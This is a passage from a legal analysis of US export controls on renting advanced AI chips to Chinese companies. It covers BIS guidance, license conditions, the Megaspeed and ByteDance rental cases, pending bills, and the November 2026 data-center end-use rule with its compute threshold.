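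Law firms also disagreed. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that a license may be necessary when the intended use or user involves military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) went further, saying that the potential BIS saw in AI training "would trigger" the catch-all controls and stressing that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. On that reading, BIS's general finding about AI training might be enough to establish the required knowledge for any Chinese customer.

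Reed Smith's reading fits the text better. If every Chinese customer met the test, the condition about weapons and military intelligence would have no effect. "Potential" is also a much weaker word than "high probability". Almost any capable model has the potential to help an intelligence agency, but that doesn't make any particular model likely to do so.

BIS's guidance on Chinese AI chips, published the same day, supports the same conclusion. Hughes Hubbard & Reed reports that BIS wrote that there was "a high probability" that the design and production of such chips had required a license. Akin notes that BIS named several Huawei chips and presumed that restrictions apply to them. BIS could have written a similar presumption about training models for Chinese companies but did not.

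The broader reading may still be a good guide to how BIS would argue a case. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* recommends asking first whether the training is for a customer located or headquartered in China or another D:5 country. If it is, the firm advises the company to treat that as a red flag and investigate, then decide whether it knows of a restricted use and therefore needs a license. The firm warns that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring an enforcement action. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* similarly says that the policy statement might let BIS impute knowledge to cloud providers "in some cases".

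### A chatbot developer and a military contractor

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to rent 2,000 H100s from an American provider to train a chatbot for online shops. The provider knows that the company is headquartered in China and will train a model. It checks who owns the company, looks for the owners on the government's lists, asks who will use the chatbot and finds no military customers. Under the policy statement, the provider doesn't need a license. If the Hangzhou company rents from a German provider instead, a distributor that sells chips to the German provider and makes similar inquiries doesn't need one either.

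The answer is less obvious if the developer plans to publish the weights, as many Chinese developers do. Anyone could download the model, including an intelligence unit of the Chinese army. If the model is good, the provider might well think it highly probable that such a unit will try it. Read literally, the test could require a license for training almost any good model meant for publication. BIS presumably had a more definite connection in mind, such as a customer or a contract, but it didn't discuss published models.

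Now suppose the developer's website advertises contracts with the Chinese armed forces. The result depends on what the contracts are for:

- **Sorting satellite images for an army reconnaissance unit.** The unit is a military-intelligence user. If the provider knows that the model is for this contract, it needs a license and should expect a refusal.
- **Planning truck deliveries for the army.** This is military work but not military intelligence, so the policy statement's test isn't met. Other rules may still restrict the supply of chips for it, such as the control on military end uses in § 744.21.
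- **Unknown work.** The provider can't simply avoid asking. If the developer refuses to explain the contracts, the provider would have trouble arguing later that it wasn't aware of a high probability.

The provider must also consider which model it is helping to train, because the condition concerns the model's use. A developer with a reconnaissance contract might rent the cluster only to train its shopping chatbot. The rental probably doesn't need a license if the chatbot's model is separate from the reconnaissance model, but it probably does if the provider knows that the developer will adapt the chatbot's underlying model for the reconnaissance unit. To find out, the provider would have to rely on the developer's statements and on public information about its business.

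### What a policy statement can change

As Morrison Foerster points out, the guidance documents aren't regulations. BIS can explain in a policy statement how it reads part 744, but it has to amend the EAR to add an activity to § 744.6 or drop the knowledge requirement. If BIS penalized a provider for training a shopping chatbot, the provider could argue that no regulation required a license.

The guidance can make it easier for BIS to prove what a company knew. After May 2025, a provider could no longer easily claim that it had never thought about military uses of AI training. BIS also reminded exporters that they can't escape a license requirement by "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information. A company that knew about the guidance and ignored a customer's military links would be in a worse position than one that ignored such links in 2023.

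The Entity List was the more serious threat to foreign companies. BIS wrote that it may add foreign parties to the list for acting against US interests, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Its example was training AI models for Chinese parties when the models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses. "Could support" is a lower standard than knowing that a model will be used that way. A foreign cloud company might therefore comply with the regulations and still lose access to American chips.

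Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this kind of threat over transactions outside the EAR to a "secondary sanction", which punishes foreigners for business that US law doesn't directly forbid them to do. The threat should work against a company like Aolani, whose business depends on Nvidia hardware. It is less predictable than a license requirement, because a company can't apply for advance permission if its transaction doesn't require a license.

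### Warning signs for chip sellers

The companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contains 11 new red flags and seven recommended checks, most of them for companies that sell chips. National Law Review observes that BIS was asking sellers to investigate cloud providers, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had asked providers to investigate their customers.

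Several red flags are familiar signs of a front company, such as a residential address, little presence online, or an address shared with a company on a government list. Others concern data centers and their users:

- The seller can't find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space to run the chips.
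- An IaaS provider doesn't or can't confirm that the users of its service aren't headquartered in China.

Two of the red flags are probably too broad to help sellers much. One applies if the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other applies if it received some before then but has received significantly more since. Together they cover almost every company that has built a large AI data center in recent years, so a seller would have to rely on the more specific red flags to decide which customers to investigate closely.

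BIS also recommended that sellers check whether a data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. It wrote that those at or above this size "merit additional scrutiny", because they may be able to give Chinese companies access to many chips for training. The figure isn't a red flag or a threshold for a license. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power about 980 servers, or 7,800 chips. Under Heim and Egan's assumptions, those chips would need about a year to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The cluster planned for Malaysia would use several times as much power.

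Checking a data center's size is reasonable because a seller can estimate its power supply more easily than its future customers' intentions. But a military-intelligence model for classifying images might need only a few hundred chips, and a data center with far less than 10 megawatts of power could train it.

Among its best practices, BIS suggested that sellers ask IaaS providers to sign a statement that they aren't giving access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The statement applies whether or not the model is meant for weapons or military intelligence. A cloud company that signed it would be promising not to provide the chips for training even a shopping chatbot for a Chinese customer, although the catch-all controls don't forbid that.

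BIS let sellers decide whether to add such statements to their existing paperwork, but warned that a customer's unwillingness to sign may be a red flag. Sellers could have used their contracts to impose a broader restriction than the regulations did, but not all of them seem to have done so. Aolani was already leasing H100s to ByteDance when the guidance came out, and the plan for 36,000 B200s became public ten months later. Nvidia's comment that the rules allow clouds outside the controlled countries "by design" is also hard to reconcile with a ban on all Chinese customers.

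### Screening remote users of chips in China

In January 2026 BIS also began regulating remote access through its review of chip exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some exports from the United States to China and Macau eligible for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, qualifies, but the B200 is too powerful.

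To get this review, the exporter must certify several things about the chips and their future users. Some conditions concern supplies for American customers and testing by an independent laboratory. The conditions on remote access are:

- **Forbidden users.** Nobody may give remote access to military or military-intelligence users, or to parties on the Entity List.
- **Screening.** The exporter must obtain a description of how the recipient checks its customers, and submit it to BIS.
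- **A list of users.** The exporter must give BIS a list of intended IaaS users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or have a parent company headquartered there.
- **Trained models.** A recipient that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to users that the application didn't disclose, unless BIS authorizes it. It also may not let a forbidden user have remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

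These conditions are broader than the May 2025 guidance in two ways. They exclude the Chinese armed forces in general, so a contract to plan the army's truck deliveries would be a problem, and they cover running models as well as training them. They also continue to apply to the finished model, so they are still of some use after a customer has downloaded it.

BIS could do this without deciding whether renting is an export. The exporter already needs a license for the chips, so BIS can refuse one unless the exporter provides the information and assurances BIS wants. BIS reviews an application under a presumption of denial if it includes neither the certification nor a commitment to submit it before export.

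The conditions will probably be hard to enforce. The exporter depends on the Chinese recipient for most of the information, and BIS has few ways to check who logs in to a data center in Shanghai. BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, using "any methods it deems appropriate", but gave no details. The list of users is also much more practical for a company that leases a cluster to three customers than for a public cloud with thousands, most of them in China.

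The rule didn't address Chinese companies' use of data centers outside China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies outside China, so ByteDance might get approval for H200s in Shanghai but would expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia. If a non-Chinese company bought the chips for a Malaysian data center, the seller ordinarily didn't need a license before November 2026, so BIS had no license application to which it could attach conditions about remote users.

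## What Chinese companies could still rent before November 2026

Suppose that in early 2026 a Chinese company with no known military ties leased 4,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a translation model. The lessor was headquartered in Singapore, had no Chinese owner, and had bought the chips from a distributor in the summer of 2025. Several American engineers on its staff kept the cluster running. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, the lease would cost about $175 million a year.

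No control that BIS was enforcing required a license for this lease or for the sale of the chips to the Singapore company. The reason varies by control.

### The lease under each control

| Control | Missing element | A change that would have triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based control on advanced chips | Location: Malaysia isn't one of the restricted countries | The data center is in Shanghai |
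| Headquarters test | Person: the buyer has no headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau | A Chinese company owns the provider, or the customer buys the chips itself |
| Supercomputer control (§ 744.23) | Location: the cluster is well over the petaflop threshold, but it isn't in a D:5 country or Macau | The data center is in Shanghai |
| Chipmaking controls (§ 744.23 and the notice under § 744.6) | End use: the customer doesn't make chips | The customer is an advanced Chinese chip factory, and the provider sends it US-controlled software |
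| US-person control (§ 744.6) | End use: the engineers are US persons performing a service, but translation isn't a listed use | The engineers know that the model is for an army reconnaissance unit |
| May 2025 policy statement | Knowledge: nobody knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use | The distributor learns of such a use before it ships the chips |
| Entity List | Person: nobody involved is on the list | BIS lists the Singapore company before it buys the chips |
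| January 2026 conditions on remote users | Location: they apply only to licenses for chips going to China or Macau | The chips go to Shanghai under such a license |
| AI Diffusion Rule | None, but BIS had announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule | BIS enforces the rule |

The control on military end uses in § 744.21 doesn't apply either, because the work isn't military.

Under the May 2025 guidance, it was a red flag if a cloud provider couldn't confirm that its users weren't headquartered in China. A provider looking for Chinese customers couldn't honestly confirm that, so the distributor still had to ask more questions. If it found no link to weapons or military intelligence, it could ship the chips. The cluster would draw about 5 megawatts, half the level at which BIS recommended extra scrutiny of a data center. A cautious distributor might have refused the sale anyway, but no regulation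 required it to.

### Changing one fact at a time

Moving the cluster to Shanghai would make the biggest difference. The distributor would need a license for the H100s, and a supplier of ordinary processors or spare parts for the same servers would need one too. But once the chips were in Shanghai, renting them out would still not be an export. Apart from any conditions in the chip license, the controls would apply to the owner's suppliers, not its customers.

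If the Singapore company turns out to have a Chinese parent, but the building in Malaysia, the chips and the customer stay the same, only the headquarters test changes. The distributor now needs a license if it knows about the parent, and should expect a refusal. A dispute about whether such a business is legal may therefore depend on who owns the provider.

The result would be the same if the Singapore company were American. Section 744.6 would then bind the company as well as its engineers, but neither would be supporting a listed use. The result would also be the same if the customer rented 40,000 chips instead of 4,000, or ran a finished model instead of training one.

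Suppose the engineers learn during the lease that the model will sort satellite images for an army reconnaissance unit. They need a license to continue and would almost certainly not get one. The Singapore company isn't a US person, so it could take them off the job and continue with Singaporean staff. Anyone who sells it more chips for this customer, knowing what they are for, needs a license. It's unclear whether the policy statement's transfer trigger covers the 4,000 chips already in Malaysia, so even this customer could perhaps have kept its lease. But the Singapore company would have risked being added to the Entity List.

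### ByteDance and Aolani

ByteDance's leases from Aolani Cloud closely resemble the worked case. They began with H100s in February 2025 and were to grow to 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. This account comes from journalists, not an official finding, and the B200 cluster was still a plan when they described it in March 2026.

The reports don't accuse either company of moving chips into China. If Aolani has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau and ByteDance was training models for its own products, the analysis is the same as for the translation company. But Aolani was to set up the cluster for a single known customer, which might weaken that conclusion because BIS could have treated ByteDance as the real end user under the headquarters test.

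### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, faces claims about both rental and smuggling. In 2023, it split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says that Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Most came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions for aiding the Chinese military. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

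The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* draws on site visits in four countries, shipment records and interviews with more than 30 people. It concludes that Megaspeed sent the chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appear to serve customers in China remotely. Thairath Online names Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's main customers and says US rules permitted renting chips to Chinese companies for use outside China.

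The New York Times also reported that such rentals aren't necessarily illegal, but said they can be if Megaspeed acted on behalf of a Chinese company. This is probably because of the headquarters test, which would cover sales to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent is in China, and perhaps also if Megaspeed was only buying for somebody else. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the US government has been investigating the company's ownership for more than a year. The government has not announced a finding.

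The smuggling allegation is that some of the chips didn't stay in Southeast Asia. Investigators have been looking into whether Megaspeed sent them on to China, which would have required a license whoever owned the company. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) gave a timeline:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
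- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announces no charges against Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia has said repeatedly that it found no evidence of diversion.

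Nvidia itself seems to have had poor information about the chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a later Nvidia chip, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

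These discrepancies don't show where the chips went. Megaspeed could generally have rented a chip in a Malaysian data center to Alibaba without a license, but if a missing chip is in Shanghai, somebody has probably broken the law. Press coverage doesn't always make this distinction. A photo caption in McQue (2026), *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes Megaspeed as "suspected of selling remote access" to Chinese companies, although selling remote access wasn't an offense by itself.

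Bloomberg reported in late November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The installation raises a question under the item-based control because the chips are physically in China. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025, and Huang's link to the data center doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

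### Megaspeed on the Entity List

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Anyone sending them an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, and BIS presumes denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It didn't state in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

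One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which CNBC, citing Reuters, identified as an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. BIS gave diversion, not remote access, as its reason for the listing, so the listing is weak evidence of whether Alibaba's rentals from Megaspeed were lawful.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would even stop chip sales, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods. A Commerce official replied that BIS didn't need the footnote, because existing rules already bring AI chips shipped abroad under US jurisdiction. The official's argument seems stronger for advanced chips, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing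 can make them subject to the EAR without the footnote. Other foreign-made equipment might not be covered.

The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to get new chips or spare parts, but it doesn't require the company to disconnect rental customers from the chips it already has.

### How much computing Chinese companies rented

On November 12, 2026, four days before BIS announced its rule on remote access, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions. Three unnamed people said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity and other companies had already contacted data center operators. Some smaller AI labs were considering large providers in Southeast Asia. The article describes only plans and inquiries and gives no quantities,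 but it suggests that renting abroad had become a normal option for Chinese developers.

The public evidence doesn't support a good estimate of total rentals to Chinese customers. An estimate would require knowing how many chips each operator runs and what share of the chips' time Chinese customers buy. Trade records can help only with the number of chips. Megaspeed's $2 billion in purchases, for example, would greatly overstate its rentals to China if many of the chips were sitting in warehouses or serving other customers. The figure would understate them if the company made further purchases, as the November 2025 imports suggest.

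The cluster planned for ByteDance would equal more than 72,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 18 of the clusters in the worked case. CSET's January 2024 judgment that the problem was small would be hard to defend for a cluster of that size.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS power over the rental itself. Representative Lawler's bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would add "remote access" to ECRA as something BIS can regulate alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Access would count as remote if:

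- a foreign person reaches an item under US jurisdiction through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent"; and
- the Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

BIS could then require licenses for remote access and punish violations by the customer or the provider. In the worked case, BIS could require a license for the lease even though the chips had already arrived in Malaysia, whether or not the engineers were American. Representative Michael Baumgartner gave almost the same example in the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), in which a Chinese firm rents a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center.

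In the bill that the House passed, the definition of remote access refers only to "a foreign person", so it could apply to a British customer as well if the Secretary made the necessary determination. Baumgartner described the definition to the House more narrowly, as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

The reference to negligence is also odd, because it describes the customer's access rather than the provider's conduct, and a customer is unlikely to rent 4,000 chips through negligence. The drafters may have been thinking of providers that don't check who their customers are. The bill keeps the existing intent standard for criminal cases, so negligence would matter mainly for civil penalties.

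Passing the bill wouldn't stop any rentals immediately, because BIS would first have to write regulations, and the bill sets no deadline for them. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the security risk, how the planned regulations address it, and their likely economic effects, but wouldn't need the committees' approval.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee supported the bill 51 to 0. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, and *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) gives the vote as 369 to 22. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as pending there. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the Senate companion bill, S. 3519 (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). That month Lawler also offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill (*Amendment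 to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

In November, after the scandal over Megaspeed and Nvidia, lawmakers from both parties prepared to attach several export control bills to the annual defense legislation. *US blacklists Megaspeed* mentions the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act among them, but not the Remote Access Security Act.

### Did BIS already have this power?

The bill to let BIS require licenses for renting chips would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power. Lawler's case for the bill assumes that it doesn't, which fits the agency's position since 2009. The bill's wording supports him. It treats remote access as an activity separate from exports and transfers, and in several places it changes ECRA's phrase "export controls" to "controls", so its drafters evidently didn't think of a remote login as a kind of export.

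But the bill may only clarify a power that BIS already has. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, which is compatible with the view that they cover it implicitly. BIS could base that view on the "end use" wording in the definition of a transfer. Amo also said that President Biden had taken steps against remote access in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued without a new law. Because the bill hasn't passed the Senate, a court would probably give little weight to its supporters' views of the existing statute.

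BIS can already control the shipment of a chip based on what the recipient will do with it, as § 744.23 does for supercomputers. BIS relied on that power for its November 2026 rule, and nothing in the bill casts doubt on it. It's much less clear that BIS could require a license from a Singapore company that already has its chips and gives a new customer a password. The bill would settle that question, so it would still matter after the November rule.

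### The Cloud Security Act

On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill that would let American cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors said that existing law prevents providers from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. A provider that suspects a customer of training a model for a foreign military might therefore hesitate to report that customer.

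Accounts of the bill differ on whether it would also impose duties. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that the bill would require know-your-customer rules to determine whether certain foreign organizations are using US data centers to train AI models. Moolenaar likewise said that it would "require" providers to verify their users' identities. The differing accounts are compatible if providers must check who their customers are but may choose whether to report them.

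Voluntary reporting would work best where a provider gains something from it, such as protection from later accusations that it ignored warning signs. A provider that earns $175 million a year from a customer has a strong reason not to look for such signs. A report also wouldn't end the lease, because the bill, as IANS describes it, doesn't require a license for renting chips.

The bill would make little difference to the lease in Malaysia, since it concerns American cloud platforms.

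## The November 2026 end-use control on data centers

In 2025, a distributor could sell 4,000 H100s to the Singapore lessor in the translation example without a license, even if it knew that a Chinese company would rent them all. Since November 19, 2026, a distributor with that knowledge has needed a license under § 744.24 of the EAR, an end-use control that BIS added for data centers that supply large amounts of AI computing to companies from China and other D:5 countries. Most earlier end-use controls depended on what the customer was making, such as a missile or an advanced chip, while § 744.24 depends mainly on where the data center's customer is headquartered and how much computing it gets.

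### What needs a license

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a person needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if they know the chips are destined for a data center that will give a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to that computing power.

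The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a data center anywhere outside the United States, including Frankfurt or Osaka, can trigger it. Early press coverage wasn't always clear about this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the restrictions as applying to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. Such a rule would have added very little, because sellers already needed a license to send advanced chips to those countries.

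The control covers "indirect" access, so it extends to resellers. Suppose a German data center leases 2,000 H100s to a Dutch cloud company, which rents them to a company in Hangzhou. A distributor that knows about this arrangement needs a license to supply the German data center, even though the data center itself has no Chinese customer.

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090, related products that the EAR classifies elsewhere (for example because they contain encryption), and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090, or ordinary processors. A supplier of ordinary processors therefore needs a license under § 744.23 to supply a supercomputer in Shanghai, but does not need one under § 744.24 to supply a data center in Malaysia.

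Normally a foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster reports that companies can't rely on this "de minimis" allowance when they know of a prohibited end use. Putting a US-origin chip into a foreign-made server therefore doesn't exempt the chip from the control.

Unlike the May 2025 guidance, the rule covers running AI models as well as training them. It treats a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s to serve a finished chatbot the same as one that rents them to train it.

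BIS reviews license applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales to Chinese companies outside China, which generally face a presumption of denial. BIS would probably block ByteDance from buying B200s for a Malaysian data center, but it might license a supplier to a non-Chinese data center that serves ByteDance. The difference makes sense if renting is easier to police than selling, as Heim and Egan argued. BIS could also attach conditions to a license. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026) suggested that the conditions BIS set in January 2026 for chip exports to China, such as customer screening, might indicate what industry should expect.

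### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing power is "significant" above 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the number of H100s needed is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760.$$

BIS seems to have used a similar figure for a high-end chip before. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule allotted to many countries with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

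The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The table compares the new threshold with the 64-bit threshold for a supercomputer.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP | Chips needed for a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 5,129 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 1,493 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 | about 2,500 |

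A data center reaches the new threshold with about half as many H100s as it would take to meet the supercomputer definition. With B200s, it takes less than a seventh as many. The gap is wider for the B200 because TPP includes low-precision speed, which the supercomputer definition leaves out. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, has a still higher TPP because of its 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia quotes roughly 15,000 trillion operations per second for the fastest version, so a little over 200 of them would reach the threshold.

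The supercomputer threshold applies to the total capacity of every chip in the system, whoever uses it, while the § 744.24 threshold applies only to the computing provided to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A data center with 50,000 H100s can therefore rent 500 of them to a Chinese customer and stay below the § 744.24 threshold.

The threshold of about 760 H100s is small by the AI industry's standards. That many chips fit in 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS recommended extra scrutiny in May 2025. Renting them for a year at $5 per chip-hour costs about $33 million. The AI Diffusion Rule's license exception for small orders would have let a single recipient get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The lease in the translation example is more than five times the new threshold. The 36,000 B200s planned for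 ByteDance in Malaysia come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold, and just five of the 500 systems would exceed it.

### What to count

TPP measures speed, although BIS refers to a "volume" of computing power, which sounds like a total over time. On its face, the threshold would cover a customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon and exclude one who rents 750 for three years. A provider can easily check the number of chips when a customer places an order, but that number is a poor measure of how much training the customer can do. Under Heim and Egan's assumptions, 750 H100s would take almost 11 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, but they could train a smaller useful model in weeks.

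It's also unclear whether a data center operator has to add up the computing it provides to all its Chinese customers, though a careful operator would. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, their total is over the threshold, though none is close to it alone.

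An operator also has to add up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings that an operator runs as one cloud region are probably linked, so 400 H100s in each would together exceed the threshold. The firm recommends that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It also considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing important subjects for public comments.

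The definition could be difficult for large cloud providers, which routinely connect data centers in many countries so that customers can move work among them. If that counts as linking, Chinese customers across all of those data centers count toward one total, and a provider could pass 12 million TPP without a single large Chinese customer.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS exempts them on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance because TikTok depends on a recommender system to choose which videos to show. On a plain reading, ByteDance can rent any number of chips for this work without triggering § 744.24, but renting a large cluster to train a chatbot would trigger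 it.

A customer who rents 2,000 H100s to recommend videos could use the same chips the next week to train a language model, so a provider would depend heavily on the customer's description of its work. A written statement from the customer would help show that the provider took care, but it wouldn't stop the customer from changing its plans.

Some good-faith uses will also be hard to classify. A shop might use a language model on one cluster to write product descriptions, answer customers' questions and suggest purchases. Only suggesting purchases is clearly recommendation.

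The exemption is a little awkward given the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) reasons for the rule. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the activities that advanced models could support, along with weapons design, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms. A social media recommender can determine how far disinformation spreads, although it doesn't write any. Presumably BIS decided that the security gained wouldn't justify restricting ordinary shopping and video apps.

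### A license for the chips, not the rental

BIS still regulates the shipment or transfer of chips, and the rule doesn't make a login an export. But BIS now also forbids sending chips to certain data centers, depending on what they do for their customers. Wiley Rein's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that the rule materially narrows, but doesn't entirely overturn, BIS's 2009 position that computing capacity is a service outside the EAR.

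For new chips, this control works much like the supercomputer control. Before shipping anything, a supplier has to ask what the data center will do. If the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it needs a license. Shipping without one breaks the law, even if no customer has logged in yet.

An owner who already holds the chips is a harder case, since nothing has to be shipped. BIS deals with this by treating the new use as a transfer (in-country). Suppose a Japanese company bought 3,000 H100s in 2024 for customers in Japan, and in December 2026 it signs a contract to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The argument goes as follows:

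1. The chips are still subject to the EAR, even though they have been in Japan for two years.
2. Under § 744.24, supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries is an end use of its own.
3. When the Japanese company starts to do this, the chips' end use changes, so the company is making a transfer.
4. The company knows about the change, because it signed the contract. It therefore needs a license before it starts.

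The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the license requirement falls on the owner or operator of the data center, "or other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies whether or not the person who has the chips took part in the original sale. The Japanese company's nationality doesn't matter either, because the control applies to the chips wherever they are held, whereas a US-person control couldn't have bound the company.

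The new rule settles a point that BIS left unclear in its May 2025 guidance, and it doesn't require any link to weapons or military intelligence.

The third step could still be challenged. When BIS explained how its supercomputer control applied to repairs, it said no transfer occurs if the repairer comes to the machine and the owner keeps possession and control. A data center that rents out its chips also keeps possession and control of them. BIS can answer that the repair question was about a new end *user*, and that a change of end *use* is enough. But the chips do almost the same physical work before and after the change. They multiply tables of numbers for paying customers, and the only difference is where those customers are headquartered. If a court decided that this isn't a change of use, the control on new shipments would survive, but the control on existing chips might not. The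 Remote Access Security Act would remove the doubt by letting BIS regulate remote access directly.

Even without a court case, an owner has strong practical reasons to comply. It needs replacement chips and will eventually want newer ones, and BIS can cut off both.

### Existing services have 90 days

The change-of-use argument doesn't work well for a data center that was already serving Chinese customers on November 19, because its chips do the same thing after the rule as before. BIS wrote a separate provision for these data centers, § 744.24(b)(3). A data center that was already providing significant computing to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, must get a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, to continue.

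As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes it, the operator must obtain a license by the deadline, not just apply for one, so an operator who applies in January could reach the deadline without an answer. BIS's introduction mentions the exemption for recommender systems directly after the deadline, which suggests that a data center doesn't need a license to continue such a service.

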